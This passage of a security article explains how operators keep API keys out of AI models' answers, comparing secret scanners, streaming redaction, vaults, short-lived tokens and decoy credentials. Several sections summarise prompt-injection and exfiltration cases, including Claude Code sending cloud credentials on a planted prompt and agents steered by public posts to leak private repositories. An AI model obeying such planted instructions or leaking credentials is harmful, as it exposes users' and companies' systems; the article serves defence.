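The simplest way to deal with Amazon's dummy key is to put it on a list of strings that the scanner lets through. A broader exception for everything ending in "EXAMPLE" would cover more dummy keys, but it would also let through real credentials that people chose themselves, such as the furniture shop's live discount code, `SOFA-40-EXAMPLE`. It is safer to list exact strings, or to apply the broad exception only to formats that an issuer generates at random, such as Amazon's keys, which would almost never end in "EXAMPLE" by chance.

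Exception lists can also mislead assessors. If an assessor plants Amazon's published key and the scanner ignores it, the scanner may be working as intended. Assessors need newly generated dummy keys that aren't on any exception list.

Nobody can list every placeholder, so some detectors learn to recognise them. *WildCode Revisited*, the study that found real keys in coding conversations with ChatGPT, used a two-step detector. Regular expressions first picked out 1,380 conversations, mainly by labels such as "SECRET" and "CLIENT_SECRET". Many of the strings were placeholders the model had written for the user to fill in. A small classifier then assessed each string using 43 measurements, and the share of digits and the entropy mattered most.

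The researchers trained the classifier on 100,000 artificial strings, half realistic keys and half placeholders. It classified 99.71% of another 15,000 artificial strings correctly and mistook 0.24% of the placeholders for keys. At that rate, it would have wrongly kept about three of the 1,380 real conversations. It wrongly kept 98, so only 111 of the 209 conversations it kept (53%) contained actual secrets. Real placeholders were evidently much more varied than the artificial ones.

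Users had supplied the key in 84 of the 82,843 conversations with code, or about one in 1,000. The true number could be higher, because the first step relied heavily on labels and the researchers don't report checking the 1,171 conversations that the classifier discarded.

### Checking with the issuer

A validity check sends the credential to the service that issued it and records whether the service accepts it. This would show that a dummy key doesn't work, and distinguish a working key that a model had memorised from one it had invented. Amazon's keys work in pairs, so the scanner would need the matching secret key as well as the key ID.

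The check takes time, needs a network connection, and requires separate code for each issuer. If the scanner sends the key to the wrong issuer, it discloses the key to another company. The check may also reject a valid key that works only inside a private network.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) argues against fixing only the keys that pass such a check. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, reports that this would miss 46% of the secrets its own scoring system rates as critical. The missed secrets include private keys and companies' own tokens, for which it has no check. Of 1.3 million secrets it couldn't check, it rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk. More than 92% were neither, so a team with limited time would still need some way to rank the unchecked secrets.

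### Blocking, removing and cancelling

GitHub's push protection scans new code when a developer uploads ("pushes") it to a repository, and rejects the upload if it finds a supported type of credential. According to GitGuardian's *GitHub Push Protection*, GitHub turned this on by default for public repositories in early 2024.

A false alarm from push protection interrupts someone's work, so GitHub accepts more misses at this stage. Push protection blocks only the most identifiable patterns, which have the fewest false positives, according to GitHub's current documentation, *Secret scanning detection scope*. For paired credentials such as Amazon's, GitHub raises an alert only if both parts are in the same file, so a page that contains only the dummy key ID causes no alert. Push protection may also miss older key formats and very large uploads, though GitHub still scans an upload after the check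 times out.

A developer who believes an alert is wrong can bypass the block. GitHub then creates an alert, records the bypass in a log and emails the owners, according to an older page, *About push protection for repositories and organizations*. Organisations can also choose who may bypass a block and add patterns for their own secrets, as GitHub's *About push protection* describes.

Redaction removes the credential and keeps the rest of the text. It suits documentation because a settings page with `[removed]` in one line is still useful. Neither blocking nor redaction helps once someone else has seen the key. The owner then has to revoke the key by cancelling it with the issuer.

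Many owners don't deactivate exposed credentials. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It also found keys in storage that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. Some companies later closed the access but left the keys active, so anyone who had copied them could still use them.

### Repositories, prompts and streaming answers

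A repository scan can finish after the upload if necessary, so the scanner has time to read whole files and compare them with one another. When Basak and colleagues ran eight scanners on 15 repositories, the fastest took about 20 seconds and the slowest almost four hours.

A prompt is also complete when the scanner receives it, but the user is waiting for a reply. The scanner can stop the prompt before it reaches the model, and the user can remove the key and resend the prompt. Kenney and colleagues recommend blocking credential patterns in chat input and offering the user a safer way to connect the service. If the scan runs on the provider's computers, the key has already left the user's machine. A scan in the browser or the coding tool can catch the key before it leaves.

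A streaming answer is harder to scan because the reader sees the text as the model writes it. Suppose a 20-character key is split into five four-character tokens. The pattern matches only when the last token arrives, and by then the reader has seen 16 characters. If each of the remaining four could be any of 36 letters and digits, a program could try all 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, possibilities if the service allows repeated guesses.

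The solution is a buffer, which holds back the newest text until the scanner has ruled out a match. The scanner has to search the joined text, since a key can begin in one token and end in another. If the longest key it looks for has *L* characters and the model writes *r* characters per second, the delay is roughly

d = L / r

If the longest key is 100 characters and the model writes 320 characters per second, the delay is about 0.3 seconds. After that, the text appears at its normal speed.

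For keys with a fixed beginning, the delay can be much shorter. The scanner holds text back only while the latest characters could be the start of a key, so most sentences pass with almost no delay. For example, if the model writes "AK", the scanner waits for the next letter, and if that letter is "r", it releases all three.

Other checks need more text. An entropy check can't run until the string ends, and a rule for paired credentials can't match until the second part appears, which may be several lines later. One common type of private key has about 1,700 characters, which would take more than five seconds at the same speed. The scanner can avoid that wait by starting to redact at the standard opening line and continuing to the closing line, but it would then also remove some harmless templates, because documentation often shows the opening line with no key after it.

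A validity check is too slow and unpredictable to run while the reader waits. An operator can redact first and check afterwards, since a mistaken redaction usually removes only a sample value. The operator should also redact saved conversations and logs, where the key would otherwise remain.

### How accurate scanners are

Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on SecretBench, a set of 818 public repositories containing 15,084 hand-labelled secrets, of which only 4,457 were distinct. In the table, recall is the share of distinct secrets that a scanner reported at least once in the right repository.

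| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| Unnamed commercial product | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield (GitGuardian) | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | under 1% | 67% |

The other three scanners had a precision of 5% or less and found between 17% and 38% of the secrets. No scanner did well on both measures. Most of GitHub's alerts were correct, but it missed almost two thirds of the secrets. SpectralOps found two thirds of the secrets, but its users would have had to sort through more than 300 alerts for each correct one.

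The scanners also differed in which types of credentials they caught. TruffleHog caught 65 of 66 database and server addresses that contained credentials, while Gitleaks caught 27. For private keys, Gitleaks caught 99% and TruffleHog caught 59%. An operator that expects its model to write database settings shouldn't choose a scanner by its overall score, and running two scanners may be worthwhile.

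These figures are from 2023, and the scanners have changed since. SecretBench also leaves out any secret that didn't match at least one of the 761 regular expressions used to find candidates, so recall in real use is probably lower.

Mishra's 2026 test covers newer versions but only ten types of credential. Mishra's own scanner found all ten, Gitleaks found eight or nine depending on how Mishra built the test set, and TruffleHog found six. A scanner nearly always finds either every key of a type or none, so the test effectively gives ten results per scanner, even though the set contains 400 keys. If Mishra's scanner and TruffleHog were equally good, the four types on which they differed would still all favor the same scanner 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), so Mishra is right not to rank them.

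In the same study, precision depended heavily on the test material. Mishra's scanner found all 400 planted keys and wrongly flagged 17 of 700 harmless lines, a precision of 96%. On 292,527 lines of real code from four projects, it raised ten alerts, all of them false. Because secrets are so rare in real code, all of a scanner's alerts can be false even if it raises only one per 29,000 lines.

### Language models as a second check

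A language model can read the code around a string and judge whether the string is a real secret. In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings from SecretBench. They used regular expressions to find candidate strings, then gave the model each one with a window of 200 characters around it.

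| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 82.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o, several examples | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, several examples | 79.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 99.7% | 97.5% |

The small Llama model did best after training, with four false alarms and 37 misses. It ran on a single graphics card, so an operator could use it without sending possible secrets to another company. It took about 0.19 seconds per string, which in a streaming answer would add to the wait for the text after the key.

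Half the strings in this test were secrets, compared with about 15% of candidates in all of SecretBench. At that lower share, GPT-4o with examples would have a precision of about 72%, and the trained Llama model would still have a precision above 98%.

The Llama result may also be inflated because SecretBench contains several copies of many secrets, and a random split can put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. The model could then recognise a secret from its training data. Rahman and colleagues also tested only strings that the regular expressions had found, so a secret that matched no expression could not count as a miss. A language model that only filters these matches can remove false alarms, but it can't find secrets that the expressions missed.

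All three comparisons used source code, so they are a reasonable guide to configuration snippets but a weaker one to runbooks, where a password may appear in an ordinary sentence.

### GitGuardian's yearly count

GitGuardian's yearly report is a common source for how many credentials people expose. The company counted 23.8 million new secrets in public GitHub commits for 2024 and 28.65 million for 2025, which it describes in its latest report as a 34% increase.

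Those two totals differ by only about 21% because GitGuardian improved its filter for false positives and applied it to its data back to 2021. The company's current chart shows 21 million for 2024, so the new filter removed roughly a tenth of the secrets in the original count. The revision probably made the series more accurate, but it also shows how much the totals depend on the company's methods. Kenney and colleagues likewise treat the count as a vendor's measurement, because it depends on which detectors the company has and how it handles duplicates.

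Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, faster than the number of secrets, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. The total number of secrets is still a fair measure of how many keys an attacker could find.

GitGuardian also reports that commits written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, 3.2% against 1.5%. Its monthly figures suggest that the gap had nearly closed by the end of the year, falling from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13 in December, close to the human rate. The two sets of figures must use different measures, because the August peak is equivalent to 3.1% and a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month.

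GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The company partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to write a key straight into the configuration file. A model trained on such guides may well write keys into files the same way.

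### What a scanner can't find

Passwords are hard to detect because people choose them freely. Of the 60 different passwords in SecretBench, Gitleaks found 51, GitHub 14 and ggshield nine. Language models don't fully solve this. Rahman and colleagues' model dismissed a login function containing the password "password" because the value looked too simple to be real. That is sensible for sample code, but some working systems use such passwords.

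A scanner also compares characters, so it can miss a credential that appears in an altered form. It can reverse common encodings before it searches, but not every possible change. It has nothing to match when an answer reveals information about a secret without containing the secret, as in the experiments with protected numbers.

Most harmful instructions contain no credentials. A runbook for making a dangerous chemical is ordinary text, with no keys or high-entropy strings, so the scanner will correctly report that it found no secrets. Operators should record that result separately from the content classifier's result, so that nobody takes it to mean the document is safe.

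## How to keep credentials out of the model's reach

An operator can keep its own keys out of a model's output by never giving them to the model, rather than relying on a secret scanner to recognise them after the model has written them. The model only specifies an action, such as looking up a sofa in the stock system, and a separate program adds the key when it makes the call. Developers usually call this program a proxy or broker, and the store that holds the keys a vault.

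The alternative is to let the agent read the key and trust it not to pass the key on. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The prompt came from the user, so the model's own safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment could have prevented this, either by blocking the transfer or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

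### What the model writes instead of a key

In the hosted containers that OpenAI's *Shell* describes, the model writes a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`. A separate program swaps in the real key, but only for destinations that the operator has approved. In the product that Kenney and colleagues tested, the agent's code contains no authentication. It names a connector, a stored record of a service's address and login method.

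*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) goes further for SSH, a common way to log in to another computer and run commands on it. Its broker runs the command itself and returns only the output, because an agent that could freely use an open connection could do almost as much as if it had the key.

### One call from request to redacted result

In the earlier example, the furniture shop's stock-checking script printed the key `DEMO-KEY-EXAMPLE`, and the agent copied it into a runbook. With a vault, the same job could go like this:

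1. An employee types the key into a masked field outside the chat. OpenClaw has a prompt of this kind, which writes the value straight into its store. The shop's vault allows the key only in the `Authorization` header of requests that read from `stock.example`.
2. Another employee asks for a troubleshooting runbook that shows a working stock check. The model writes a request to `https://stock.example/items/sofa-40` with the header `Authorization: Bearer $STOCK_KEY`.
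3. The proxy checks the request before it uses the key. In Jin and colleagues' design, it confirms that the session is active, that the request doesn't repeat an earlier one, and that the permission hasn't expired, run out or been withdrawn. Then it compares the address, method and content with what the permission allows.
4. The proxy replaces `$STOCK_KEY` with the real key in that one header and sends the request.
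5. Someone has left debugging switched on at the stock service, so the reply includes the header that the service received: `"stock": 12, "auth": "Bearer DEMO-KEY-EXAMPLE"`. The proxy searches the reply for the exact key and removes it.
6. The model receives `"stock": 12, "auth": "Bearer [removed]"` and copies that into the runbook. The proxy's log records the name of the key and the address, but not the key itself.

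*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that handles keys in much this way. If the system can read the traffic, it also blocks requests that contain the key or its placeholder in the wrong place.

The fifth step is easy to forget. OpenAI's code example sends a dummy key to a public service that returns the headers it receives. For the key to stay out of the model's context, as the documentation says it will, the program that adds the key to the request must also remove it from the response.

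### The September 2026 evaluation

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault of their own company, Corvic AI, on 27 September 2026. Their threat model has five stages: someone introduces a key, the system copies it into histories and logs, an attack or a mistake causes it to be disclosed or misused, a service carries out the action, and the key remains usable elsewhere afterwards. They argue that a vault can eliminate the first two stages but does not by itself address the last two.

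They ran two experiments inside the product's isolated Python environment, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, an economic data service. Each experiment used a fixed set of probes whose expected results they wrote down beforehand. The table lists the main probes.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Call GitHub through its connector | Worked, although the code held no key |
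| Search the environment variables and process environment file | No key found |
| Look in 12 common credential locations | None existed |
| Call three services that return what they receive | No key came back |
| Call OpenAI's API, which had no connector | Rejected for lack of a key |
| Request cloud credentials from two internal addresses | No response within six seconds |

All 16 probes gave the expected security result. The test had to include a successful GitHub call, because an environment with no network access would have passed most of the other checks. No key leaked, but the FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header and FRED reads it from the URL.

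The evaluation didn't compare the system with others or report leak rates. It also didn't measure how well the boundary holds when an attacker manipulates a model, and Kenney and colleagues say the most valuable next test would be a standard prompt-injection benchmark. The three services that return what they receive were not approved destinations, so the vault never sent them a key. The evaluation didn't test the harder case, in which an approved service returns the key.

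Kenney and colleagues also report that they did not test redirects, token renewal or heavy simultaneous use, and did not verify the vault's encryption, the completeness of its logs or its separation of customers. They describe the study as a small functional check that can't be used to estimate how often leaks occur.

Jin and colleagues tested their own broker for leaks. In the HTTP tests, prompts designed to extract an API key succeeded every time in two systems that gave the agent the key, and never with the broker. But the paper barely describes those two systems, and the tests used scripted drivers and fixed prompts. The 100% and 0% rates probably reflect whether the agent had the key more than how often a model would reveal it. In the SSH tests, no system leaked a key. No system allowed unauthorised use of a credential in either set of tests, so the tests provide no evidence that the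 broker reduces misuse.

### Permitted actions, leaky replies and memorised keys

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, points out that an attacker who takes over an agent behind a proxy can't copy the key but can still send requests through the proxy. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that have no access to secrets, but warns that a manipulated one could still flood a project with pointless reports. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes a more serious case from July 2026. The security company Noma used a public post to steer an agent that could read private repositories and publish comments, and could therefore disclose private data without seeing a key.

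The furniture shop could move its discount code out of the system prompt and into the checkout software. The assistant would then request a discount for an order without knowing the code, so it couldn't reveal the code on a settings page. But a customer might still talk the assistant into requesting the discount, so the checkout software should check for the manager's approval itself.

A second gap is in the replies from services. *Airlock* (2026), a design for isolating agents, warns that these may leak credentials, for example by returning request headers. Like a scanner, a proxy may miss an encoded copy of a key. It also has no record of other secrets in a reply, such as a database password on the stock service's settings page, though a secret scanner might find that password.

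The vault also does not protect keys that the model memorised in training or that a user pastes into the chat. If the model writes a stranger's memorised key into a configuration file, the proxy is not involved, because the model is only writing text.

### Narrow permissions and short lifetimes

In Kenney and colleagues' ratings, the vault helped least with keys that allow too much. They scored each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from 1 to 5. With the vault, the score for a pasted secret fell from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connector fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a key that can delete records can still delete them when a proxy adds it to a request.

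*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious post led an agent to publish the contents of private repositories. The agent's single token covered every repository its user could reach. A token for one repository would have limited the damage to that repository. The furniture shop could likewise give its runbook agent a key that can read stock levels but not change them, and require a person's approval for refunds or deletions.

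Many tools make such limits difficult. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect models to tools. It found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without sharing a password.

A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key works. If theft is equally likely at any point in a key's life, the thief has half the lifetime left on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token. Thirty minutes may still be enough for an automated attack. A short lifetime does little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the proxy keeps adding fresh tokens to the agent's requests until the session ends.

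Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. The virtual machine instead receives a token with reduced permissions for a single session, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own access.

Most tokens, including those stored in a vault, work for anyone who has a copy. Ganesan proposes binding each token to a private key in secure hardware, so that a copied token is useless on its own. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, and services would have to support such tokens.

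### Rotation

Rotation means replacing a key regularly, or immediately after a suspected leak. A vault makes this easier because the operator changes one record instead of searching prompts, scripts and settings files for copies. The operator still has to cancel the old key with the issuer.

The new key may also take time to reach a running agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* states that a changed global secret takes effect only after the user recreates the agent's sandbox, although Docker can fetch keys from an outside store when the proxy needs them. According to 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, the company's service looks up credentials again on every chat turn, so a replacement takes about one turn to reach the agent. An operator should rehearse a rotation while an agent is running, because cancelling the old key too early would interrupt the agent's work.

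### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, gives access to nothing and raises an alarm when someone uses it. The idea is much older than language model agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising it, and Juels and Rivest with a version for stolen password databases.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, place decoys in the model's context while the software that runs the tools holds the real keys. If an attacker picks one visible credential at random, the chance of detection is

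P(detect) = k / (m + k) · (1 − β)

Here *k* is the number of decoys, *m* is the number of real keys the model can see, and *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With four decoys, one real key and a miss rate of 5%, the chance of detecting a leak is 0.8 × 0.95 = 76%. If all the real keys are in a vault, *m* is zero and the chance rises to 95%. The formula no longer holds if the attacker can tell which key is real, for instance because it is labelled with what it opens.

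In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested what decoys add to ordinary protection. In 60 sessions, a small language model acting as the attacker tried to export records from a mock service.

| Debug page | Records exported | Attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Shows a decoy | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the prevention came from removing the real key, and the decoy added detection. The decoy's placement also seems to matter. In two earlier sessions, another model ignored decoys elsewhere on the service and took the real key from the debug page. Both models were small and were tested on only one mock service, so stronger agents may behave differently.

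An alarm doesn't prove an attack. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt but used the decoy anyway and lost its access. A temporary block, such as the 15-minute one in this study, is therefore safer than a permanent ban. An agent might also copy a decoy into a runbook, and an employee who followed the runbook would then set off the alarm.

### Costs compared with scanning answers

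A vault adds almost no delay. Jin and colleagues' broker added a median of 0.15 milliseconds to an HTTP call and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, in tests that used only local services and no language model. By comparison, the buffer in the earlier example of scanning a streaming answer delayed the text by about 0.3 seconds.

Setup and maintenance are the larger burdens. Someone has to create a correct record for every service, and the FRED failure shows how easily a record can be wrong. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted web traffic before adding a key, and programs that expect to read a key themselves may need changes. GitHub describes a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to tools and files. A scanner requires fewer changes to the tools, but it has to check every answer, and it will sometimes miss a credential or raise a false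 alarm.

A vault also concentrates risk, since someone who breaks into it may get every key. The proxy needs careful testing as well. Anthropic reports that attackers could use their own key to send files out of Claude Cowork through an approved address. It fixed the problem by accepting only the session's own token there. In its experience, established isolation software held up, but the custom proxy failed.

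A chatbot with no tools and no credentials in its prompt has nothing to put in a vault, so scanning for memorised and pasted keys is enough. An agent that logs in to services should have a vault before a scanner, because a scanner can miss a key or find it too late. The agent also needs a scanner if its answers, files or messages reach people who aren't allowed to see everything it reads. GitHub uses both. It keeps keys away from its agents and removes secrets from what they write before publishing it.
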